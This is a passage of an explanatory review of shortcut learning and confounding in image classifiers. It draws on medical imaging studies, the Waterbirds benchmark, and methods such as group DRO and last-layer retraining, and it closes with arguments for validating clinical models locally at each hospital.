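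The same confounding happens inside a single hospital, so training a model only on a hospital's own patients does not prevent it. Mount Sinai's wards used portable units from Konica Minolta, and its emergency department used units from Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white. A network correctly identified which of the two departments each of 6,254 test images came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of portable X-rays, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so the make of the unit helped predict the disease. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only later, when they looked through the images by hand.

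### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The pneumonia network closely matches the two-hospital example. Its AUC of 0.931 came from a pooled test on patients from Mount Sinai and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where pneumonia was far rarer. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 from a trivial model that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. The real network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone.

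The network's score in Indiana was 0.815, so it was about as good at detecting pneumonia there as among new patients at Mount Sinai. The apparent drop came mostly from the pooled score, which was inflated by the network's ability to tell two hospitals apart. This is the case of the new hospital with one scanner. The 95% confidence interval for Indiana runs from 0.745 to 0.885, so a modest real decline or improvement is also possible.

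The full results of the retraining experiment test the explanation more directly. Each training sample had 10,000 patients from each system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on familiar hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

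The network gained at home from the association whichever hospital had the sicker patients, as the confounding account predicts.

The results in the right-hand column don't quite fit this explanation, though. In the two-hospital example, the best predictor uses the scanner in addition to the sign, so when the scanner stops varying, it loses only the accuracy the scanner added. By that reasoning, the Indiana AUC should have stayed near 0.73 in every row, but it fell in all four unbalanced ones. Chance may account for some of this, since every row relies on the same few positive X-rays. Some Indiana images may also have resembled Mount Sinai's and others NIH's, which would have distorted the ranking. Or the networks may have learned less about pneumonia when using the hospital was an easier way to reduce the error. Bayes' rule doesn't predict that, so it would have to come from the training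 procedure.

### Hip fractures

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, asked how much of a fracture detector's performance would remain if they removed every confounder they could measure. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, about 3% of which showed a fracture, and trained a separate model to predict each of 20 variables from the image. The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78. The models that predicted the scanner's brand and exact product model scored higher, at 0.98 and 1.00, even though the team had given every image the same average brightness and contrast.

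A model predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 using only facts such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, without the image. Adding the image did not improve the AUC.

The team then built test sets in which such facts could no longer help predict fractures. They matched each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, keeping the patients and circumstances as similar as possible.

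| How the team chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also on scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model had predicted fractures indirectly, through the patient and hospital variables.

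The model was crude, however. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and summarised the output in the ten numbers that captured most of the variation between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. This process probably removed details as fine as a hairline crack, so the model may have relied on the scanner because it had little information about fractures.

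A second detector supports that reading. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on predictions from a model that Gale and colleagues had built at the University of Adelaide, and the model's AUC was 0.99 both before and after. Gale's team had twice as many training images and a fracture rate of 12%. They also used an extra network to crop each image to the hip joint and kept the crop at high resolution. The comparison is imperfect because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on and all the patients came from emergency departments. But the two-hospital arithmetic also indicates that confounded data do the most damage where the disease is hard to see. If the sign in Adelaide had a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, the scanner would raise the pooled AUC only from 0.990 to 0.994, and reversing the link would lower it only to 0.986.

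Badgeley and colleagues accept that a model working alone can use the scanner if this improves its predictions. But it can cause errors when a doctor combines the model's output with other knowledge. Suppose the two-hospital model reports a 63% risk for a patient at A, where the doctor knows that the normal risk is 30%. If she thinks the model looks only at the lungs, she will compare 63% with the average risk of 17.5% in the pooled data, read the difference as evidence from the image, and apply it to her hospital's 30%. She arrives at 78% instead of the correct 63% because she has adjusted for her hospital's higher risk, which the model had already included.

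### Skin markings and knee X-rays

Matched patients may still differ in other ways. Winkler and colleagues avoided this problem in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) by photographing the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without and then with violet ink, which doctors often use to mark a suspicious mole before removing it. They gave both sets of images to a melanoma-detection network sold in Europe as an approved medical device. The network raised false alarms on 17 of the harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. Cropping the images to exclude the ink reduced the number to 3.

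The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the melanoma scores of moles in general, so their ranking stayed mostly the same, but many harmless moles crossed the threshold. The two-hospital model fails in the same way when every patient has the same scanner. The ink experiment is stronger evidence of reliance on a spurious feature than any of the hospital studies, because only the ink changed. It is less certain that this reliance came from how the data were collected. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas among the network's 120,000 training images, which is plausible but is still an inference from the network's behaviour.

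A team at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, chose a prediction task for which knee X-rays contain no real sign. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that the team trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from 4,789 patients at five sites to predict who avoids beer and who avoids refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A model can reach similar figures from the scanner alone, as in the two-hospital example, where a model given only the scanner has an AUC of 0.72.

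According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. They may also have picked up on patients' sex and age, which can affect both the knee and drinking habits. In either case, the networks were not detecting an effect of beer on the knee. The heatmaps commonly used to explain such predictions would not have revealed this. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a commentary on language about AI, points out that the heatmaps for the bean predictions were as spurious as the predictions themselves.

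### Controlled datasets

Researchers can rarely tell from hospital archives what a network would have learned without the confounder. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) built datasets that allow this comparison, using breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients with cancer at one hospital. The task was to decide whether a single slice contained tumour. In one version, all the tumour slices for training and validation came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all the tumour-free slices came from 3-tesla scanners. A stronger field gives a sharper, less noisy picture, but people can't tell the two kinds of image apart by eye.

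Two common types of network scored 99% on the validation images but only 52% and 55% on test patients for whom field strength and tumour were unrelated. The same types of network scored roughly 77% to 82% after training on data without the confounder. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with new random samples of patients. Each time, validation accuracy rose to about 100% within a few passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed near 50%. Turning the tumour-free slices upside down had the same effect.

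The confounding account predicts this result. If field strength predicts the label in every training case, nothing in the data favours a network that detects tumours, and choosing the model with the best validation score favours one that detects the scanner. But Won and colleagues also set up equally perfect associations with the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status and type of surgery, and test accuracy in those cases was 69% to 77%. The datasets differed in size, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the networks still exploited some perfect cues completely and others only partly. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) found that how much a network relies on a shortcut correlates with the shortcut's visual complexity. Bayes' rule has no term for visual complexity. The data determine which cues predict the label, but something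 in the learning procedure seems to influence which of them a network uses.

Not every drop in performance on a new scanner comes from confounding. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) trained models to outline structures on lung scans from three manufacturers and tested them on a fourth, Siemens. The overlap between the models' outlines and human ones fell by 5 to 6 points out of 100. There is no obvious reason for a scanner's make to predict where a radiologist draws an outline, so the images may simply have looked unfamiliar. In other cases, the make may matter little. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) found that training and testing on heart ultrasounds from the same manufacturer's machines did not consistently help, and suggested that scanning protocols, export settings, annotation habits and the mix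 of patients may contribute.

### Unknown confounders

If confounded data cause the failures, the remedy is to collect or select data so that sick and healthy patients differ only in the disease. The usual objection is that developers can balance only what they have recorded. Someone who matched the hip X-rays on age and sex would have seen the AUC fall only from 0.77 to 0.76 and concluded that the model was sound. Badgeley and colleagues had 19 patient and hospital variables, and the image files contained hundreds more fields. Dartmouth Health reports that the Dartmouth team's attempts to remove confounders from the knee X-rays were only marginally successful, because a network that could no longer use one cue learned another that it had not used before.

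The unrecorded confounder can even be a second disease. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. Adding one disease raised existing models' scores for other diseases, which could mean that the models had learned which diseases tend to occur together. The confounder could also be something nobody looks for because no human can see it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't.

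Developers don't need a list of cues if they can break the association between hospital and disease in the training data. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospital systems the same pneumonia rate, the hospital no longer predicted the disease. No trace of the hospital could then help the network, whether it was a metal token, a compression pattern or something no one has identified, and the network's AUC was practically the same in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. But equalizing rates between hospitals doesn't remove the association between portable scanners and disease within one of them.

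Missed confounders may also do less harm than the objection implies. If the prevalence at the two hypothetical hospitals were 20% and 15%, the scanner would raise the pooled AUC from 0.80 to only 0.81, and reversing the two prevalences would lower it to 0.79. In experiments on chest X-rays and eye scans, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* likewise found that how much models relied on a shortcut depended on the degree of confounding in the training data. Many weak confounders could still have the combined effect of a strong one if they all biased predictions in the same direction.

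Developers can also randomize the appearance of training images so that it gives no information about the label. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) describes training on synthetic brain images generated from a map of the anatomy. A program moves and deforms the map, then assigns each structure a random brightness. This addresses scanner differences that nobody has listed, but not confounders that change the anatomy itself, such as age.

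Correcting the images after collection is riskier. Brain researchers often adjust each measurement so that its average and spread are the same at every site. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that a simple classifier can sometimes still identify the site afterwards. It defines a site to include the people recruited there as well as the scanner and its settings, so differences between sites partly reflect real differences between the people. In the two-hospital example, 38% of patients at A have the sign and 23% at B, entirely because more people at A are ill. Making the two averages equal would remove evidence of the disease along with the scanner's effects.

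Selecting balanced data avoids this danger but can mean discarding most of the images. To match the hip X-rays on every variable they had recorded, Badgeley and colleagues had to cut a test set of 5,970 images to 411.

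## The learning procedure as the explanation, with bird backgrounds as the case

In the two-hospital example, recognising the scanner helped only because the shadow on the lung was an unreliable sign of disease. But networks often rely on a spurious feature even when the right feature is visible and sufficient. Some researchers therefore look for the cause in the learning procedure, which they think favours the features that are easiest to learn.

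### Waterbirds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds, which show oceans or lakes, or land backgrounds, which show forests. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird are on the matching background.

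| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95%, but gets all 240 images in the two minority groups wrong. A classifier that recognises the birds can get every image right, because the label depends only on the species. The background adds no information when the bird is clearly visible, so minimising errors does not by itself explain why a model would use it.

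In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the rare groups have enough images to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst of the four, alongside an average weighted to match the training set. They used ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on other photographs. After standard training, it classified every training image correctly and scored 97.3% on average on the test set, but only 60.0% on the worst group.

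The network seems to learn the background first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the images, average test accuracy was 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. At that point the network behaved almost exactly like the classifier that sees only the background.

### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average error, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute about 1%. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum. For each group g with n_g training images, let

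R_g(f) = (1/n_g) × (the sum of loss(f(x), y) over the images in group g).

Group DRO looks for the model f that makes the largest of these numbers as small as possible:

minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f).

Suppose one model uses only the background and another makes errors on 10% of the images in every group. The background model has the lower average error, 5% compared with 10%, so standard training favors it. But its worst-group error is 100%, so group DRO favors the other model, whose worst-group error is 10%. The group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and uses the weights to scale the corrections to the model.

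Group DRO has little effect if the network can memorise its training set. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero in all four groups, so the average loss and the highest group loss are both near their minimum. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a penalty on large parameters that was 10,000 times stronger than usual, which stopped the network from fitting every image.

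| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty made standard training much worse for the rare groups. When a network can't fit every image, fitting the rare groups poorly raises the average loss least. The size adjustment in the last row adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant chosen by the developers. This amount is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land, which pushes training to fit the small group better, offsetting its larger generalisation gap.

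The best evidence that the learning procedure is to blame comes from comparing two procedures on the same images with the same type of network. After a wider search for good settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with standard training and 91.4% with group DRO, so the images must have contained enough information to recognise the birds.

Group DRO did have an advantage, though, because every training bird came with a label for its background. The labels need not be perfect. In a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, the spurious feature was the person's sex. Sagawa and colleagues instead gave the method labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, though choosing lipstick still required someone to suspect that sex mattered. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right label and 37.8% with standard training.

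Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found a partial substitute for such labels. They trained a network briefly, collected the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second network that gave those examples extra weight. On average across four tasks, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. The method works because a briefly trained network makes most of its errors in the groups where the spurious feature misleads, which is further evidence that networks learn the spurious feature early. But they still needed group labels on a small validation set to choose the method's settings.

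### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

A network may learn the background first because of simplicity bias, a tendency to use simple features and neglect complicated ones that predict the label at least as well. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of it in 2020 with images made of two halves, an experiment that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) repeated in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to tell apart, such as a car or a truck. In training, both halves predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the top half, and when the two halves indicated different labels in the test, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

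Once a network has learned the easy feature, it has less incentive to learn the other one. Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation. With the usual loss function for two classes, training multiplies each image's influence on the weights by

1 / (1 + e^m),

where m is the network's score in favour of the correct answer. At the start m is 0, so each of the 4,795 Waterbirds images has an influence of 0.5, about 2,400 in total. Now suppose the network has learned the background and nothing else, and that this contributes 3 to the score. For the 4,555 images with a matching background, m is 3 and the influence drops to 0.047. For the other 240, m is −3 and the influence rises to 0.953. The total is now about 445, less than a fifth of what it was, and more than half of it comes from 240 images. The network has thousands of pictures of birds but learns about birds mainly from these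 few. If it then memorises them, their influence disappears as well.

The explanation is circular unless "simple" is defined independently of which features a network tends to learn. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that for natural images it is still unclear what makes a feature easy or hard to learn. A forest background is plausibly easier to learn than the shape of a beak, because it fills most of the picture and has a characteristic colour and texture, but the Waterbirds results don't establish this.

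### Two skews in the data

The argument would be stronger if standard training went wrong even when the right feature was as simple as the spurious one. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study only tasks where the right feature predicts the label perfectly and a straight line can separate the classes. They find two ways a linear model can still go wrong.

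Suppose the model takes two numbers as input. The first, x, describes the bird and is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. The second, z, is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The model computes ax + bz and classifies the bird as a waterbird if the result is positive. With enough training, gradient descent converges to the direction of the smallest weights, measured by √(a² + b²), that give every waterbird in the training set a score of at least 1 and every landbird a score of at most −1.

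If x is always exactly 1 or −1, waterbirds on water require a + b ≥ 1 and waterbirds on land require a − b ≥ 1. The landbirds give the same two conditions. The smallest weights that satisfy both are a = 1 and b = 0, so the model ignores the background. The conditions are the same whether the backgrounds match the birds in 60% of the images or 99%, so the weights are too.

Real birds vary, however, and a large group is likely to contain harder cases than a small one. Suppose the least typical waterbird on water has x = 0.5, while the least typical one on land has x = 2, and the landbirds mirror this. The conditions are now

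0.5a + b ≥ 1 and 2a − b ≥ 1.

A model that uses only the bird needs a = 2, so its weights have size 2. A model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 also meets both conditions, and its weights have size √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Training favors the second model because its weights are smaller, and that model uses the background to help with the hard birds in the large groups. If a new waterbird with x = 0.5 appears on land, the second model gives it a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and classifies it as a landbird, while the bird-only model would classify it correctly.

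Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority images by the bird alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the images that way. For tasks of this kind they prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1.

When the minority groups are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and b can't be above zero. As r shrinks towards zero, the lower bound on b approaches 1. In the example, r is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which allows b to be anything from 0 to 3, so the bounds don't narrow b much in moderate cases. The argument also depends on larger samples needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder images, but they don't prove it.

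The other failure, a statistical skew, arises because training has to stop at some point. Go back to the case where x is always 1 or −1, with backgrounds that match 95% of the time. The smallest weights ignore the background, but gradient descent doesn't start there. In its first step it pushes a in proportion to 1 and b in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so at first the model relies on the background almost as much as on the bird. For the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, with both weights starting at zero, the equations have an exact solution after training time t:

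a + b = ln(1 + 1.9t) and a − b = ln(1 + 0.1t).

The ratio b/a falls from 0.62 at t = 10 to 0.24 at t = 1,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. The early reliance on the background fades very slowly because the images that could correct it have less and less influence as the model gets them right.

To test whether this also happens in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious cue that matched its label and once with a cue that didn't. They duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which images are hard, so they create no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the cue, for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

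The two skews make it harder to separate the effect of the learning procedure from that of the data. Both come from the association between background and bird, and both disappear when the groups are balanced. But the association should be harmless when a perfect bird feature is available. It becomes harmful only because gradient descent tends toward small weights and is very slow to correct its first steps.

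### Why a larger model can do worse

Giving more weight to the minority groups should counteract the skews, and in small models it does. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that it stops working as models grow. They weighted the images so that each group counted equally, then varied the size of the model. On the hair-colour task, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, with a simpler kind of model, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted every training image. Average error fell as models grew on both tasks.

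Their explanation is that a large model can fit the training set by learning a rule and memorising the exceptions, and that training favours the rule with the fewest exceptions. On Waterbirds, the background rule has 240 exceptions. A rule based on the birds' appearance would have about 480 if the model could recognise only 90% of them that way, so a large model learns the background rule. A small model can't memorise the 240 exceptions, and it can't ignore them because they count for half of the weighted loss, so it has to learn to recognise the birds.

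Sagawa and colleagues prove this for a linear model with many random features it can use to memorise examples. The weights it needs grow with the number of minority examples if it uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the right one. With enough random features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a model without them stays below one quarter. The proof assumes at most one minority example in about 2,000, but simulations with one in ten showed the same pattern. The harm disappeared when the groups were the same size or when the spurious feature carried no information.

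This led them to cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which kept less than 5% of the Waterbirds images. Large models trained on the remaining data did about as well as, or better than, the best small models trained on everything. For hair colour, worst-group error fell from 25.6% to 15.1%, with average error about the same. Removing images from the majority groups helps because a model using the right rule then has fewer hard birds to memorise.

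Sagawa and colleagues, however, found high worst-group error in models of every size when trained without extra weight on minority groups, so size is not the cause of the failure in ordinary training. Their explanation also assumes that the right feature is noisier than the spurious one, so the background carries useful information about birds that are hard to classify. This makes their explanation closer to the confounding account than Nagarajan and colleagues' argument is. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* likewise proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on familiar data, so a learner sometimes has to give up accuracy on that data to avoid the spurious feature.

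### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network still learns anything about birds when standard training leads it to rely on the background. They trained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then showed it each test bird twice, once on its usual background and once on plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Training images | Test birds on land or water | Test birds on grey |
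|---|---|---|
| Half on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks that had relied on the background recognised birds without it almost as well as the network trained only on birds against grey. This was true even when every training bird was on its matching background, so that no training image showed that the bird mattered more than the background. The networks' score for a complete picture was close to the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

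That suggests a repair that takes little computation. The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only these final weights, on a small dataset in which background and bird were unrelated. On the usual tests for spurious features, this matched or beat the best existing methods, which often retrain the whole network.

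The success of this repair implies that the network had encoded the bird but given it too little weight. This weakens the case for the extreme form of simplicity bias. Kirichenko and colleagues could often recover the harder half of the two-part images from the networks' features, even where worst-group accuracy had been 0%. They failed only when the easy half predicted the label perfectly and the hard half showed cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images were exceptions to that perfect match, they could recover the cars and trucks too.

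The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds there rather than from Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without such pretraining, including the two-part images. A more serious concern is that the repair may not work outside these benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst group but leaves the model vulnerable to spurious features. Retraining the last layer can't add a feature that the network never learned, and a small or faint sign of disease may be such a feature.

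### Natural backgrounds and bird sounds

Waterbirds is artificial. Its makers pasted cut-out birds onto only two kinds of background and chose the 95% themselves. But models also rely on backgrounds in ordinary photographs. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues separated the objects in ImageNet pictures from their backgrounds and recombined them. Models could often name the object from the background alone. When the researchers picked the most misleading backgrounds, models misclassified up to about 88% of the objects they otherwise recognised. That figure is a worst case over many backgrounds and doesn't indicate how often a model would fail in use. The more accurate models also relied on backgrounds less. Studies of camera traps, which photograph wild animals automatically, raise the same problem at real sites.

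Bird recordings show how easily people can blame background for a failure that has another cause. Most labelled recordings are focal, meaning a person pointed a directional microphone at one bird. Conservation projects mostly use soundscapes, which unattended microphones record from all directions. Models trained on focal recordings tend to do worse on soundscapes, and researchers usually blame the difference in recording style. Perry, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying domain shifts in bioacoustic recording style between focal and soundscape recordings*, checked this explanation but did not measure the drop in performance. They took 2,000 five-second clips of each type from each of seven regions and calculated simple measures of the sound, such as its entropy. Two of these measures were enough to tell the types apart with an average accuracy of 83%.

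If recording style caused the errors, the same measures should predict which soundscapes a model handles poorly. Perry and colleagues tested this with Perch, a Google model trained mainly on focal recordings. The measures correlated only weakly with the model's loss, positively in some regions and negatively in others. The number of species calling at once did predict the loss, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.90 among clips with at least one labelled bird. Among clips with a single species, the recording-style measures were useful in only two of the seven regions.

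These results suggest that soundscapes are hard for Perch largely because several birds call at the same time, rather than because Perch relies on a shortcut. Perry and colleagues also raise the possibility that Perch copes with changes in recording style better than they expected. They haven't ruled out an effect of style, because they did not control for differences between recording sites and because loss is not the same as accuracy. But to attribute errors to a difference in sound between training and test recordings, researchers have to show that the difference causes the errors, not only that it exists.

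### Feature contamination

All the mechanisms so far start from an association between the spurious feature and the label. *Feature Contamination* (2024) argues that networks can also fail because of features that have no association with the label. It reports that a network trained to copy the internal features of another network could still fail on unfamiliar data where the other network did well. It traces the problem to the way individual units in a network learn.

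Suppose that every training image is bright, whichever bird it shows. In a linear model, waterbirds push the weight on brightness up and landbirds push it down by the same amount, so it stays at zero. But a unit in a neural network typically outputs zero for some inputs and learns only from the others, so a unit that responds only to waterbirds gets only the upward push. It becomes a detector of waterbirds in bright pictures, although brightness is unrelated to the species. This does no harm on familiar images, but at a darker site the unit may respond too weakly or not at all.

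If this is right, balancing the groups won't be enough, since the feature was never associated with the label. Two experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues look like examples. In one, they added a coloured line to every CIFAR-10 image regardless of class, and accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points when the line was brighter in the test images. In the other, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were green. But Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the second result to a hidden association they found between the label and a combination of the colour channels. That would make the combination a spurious feature, though not one that a person would notice.

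On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues help separate the two accounts. Balancing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 91.9%, about the level that group DRO reached without changing the images. Most of the failure on this dataset therefore depends on the association between background and bird. A background that was present but uninformative lowered accuracy by at most about three points, from the 94.7% that the same network reached on grey to 91.9%. But the network trained only on grey dropped from 95.5% to 75.2% when the test birds appeared on land or water, almost as low as standard training on the confounded images. No spurious association in the Waterbirds training data can explain this drop, because every bird this network was trained on had the same grey background.

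## The view that every site must validate its own model

Careful data collection and training can't prepare a model for a setting its developers never thought of, as the network trained on grey backgrounds illustrates. Some researchers, most of them in medicine, conclude that developers should stop aiming for models that work everywhere. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it, and to keep testing it afterwards.

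### Models that fit one hospital

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, make the case with a hypothetical example. Hospital A, a large referral centre, builds a model that flags patients at high risk of a contagious hospital-acquired infection, which helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results, because A has a policy controlling antibiotic use and B does not. The model had learned to predict infections under that policy. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for A to give it up, since A has shown that it works on its own new patients, but A should know to update the model if it drops the policy.

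Proponents of local validation argue that people ask for models that work everywhere because they want assurance that a model will work at their own hospital. A universal model would provide that assurance, but so would a good test at that hospital. Insisting on universality also has a drawback, because much of what predicts a patient's outcome is local. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death largely learns how staff and families at one hospital make that decision. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of intensive-care outcomes across hospitals, found that simple models trained only on local data often outperformed complex ones trained elsewhere.

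Among the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues retrained, those with the highest AUC on familiar hospitals had the lowest in Indiana. Their advantage came from telling two hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor who works in one of them, because a local cue is useful only if it varies among the patients at that site. The result therefore isn't a clear example of this trade-off.

Futoma and colleagues make exceptions. They think broad validity may be feasible for some imaging tasks, such as detecting eye disease in diabetics, and desirable when researchers want to understand a disease. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says that a model based only on biology should work for everyone, whereas a model that predicts hospital readmissions depends on how a hospital operates.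 If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai, he would suspect that something was wrong with it. X-rays fall between these two cases because they show the body but also carry traces of the scanner and the hospital.

### Why one successful test is not enough

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that we should expect a model's performance to vary because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

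A study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries illustrates the first reason. Tumours were malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% elsewhere, and every model in the study had a higher AUC at the cancer centres. For the second reason, Van Calster and colleagues cite an experiment in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on the same 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on only 52, so a model's score would depend on whose labels the hospital used.

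The third reason mostly affects calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the event occurs. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC did not decline steadily over those years, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the worsening calibration.

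A Covid-19 model's average performance across many sites was a poor guide to how it would perform at a new one. Researchers tested the model on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found a pooled AUC of 0.77. From the spread of the results, they calculated that the AUC in a new group would probably lie between 0.63 and 0.87, and that the number of deaths could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. A hospital needs its own data to find out where it falls in those ranges.

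Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation, at many sites, so that researchers can measure how much performance varies. They object to the claim that a model "is validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may take this claim as approval to use the model. Van Calster and colleagues also question some journals' rule that every new model needs one external test, because the rule may encourage researchers to report whichever site gave a good result.

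### Recurring local validation

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further and propose replacing external validation with repeated tests at each site. Their main example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would fit the next version to each hospital's patients.

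Under their proposal, a hospital first runs the model on its past records. Next it runs the model in silent mode, recording predictions for current patients without showing them to doctors, and staff later compare the predictions with what happened. The developers adjust the model to the local data before doctors start using it. The hospital then keeps repeating the tests while the model is in use. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a shorter version of the argument by the same team, adds that only local tests can account for how doctors at a site act on the output.

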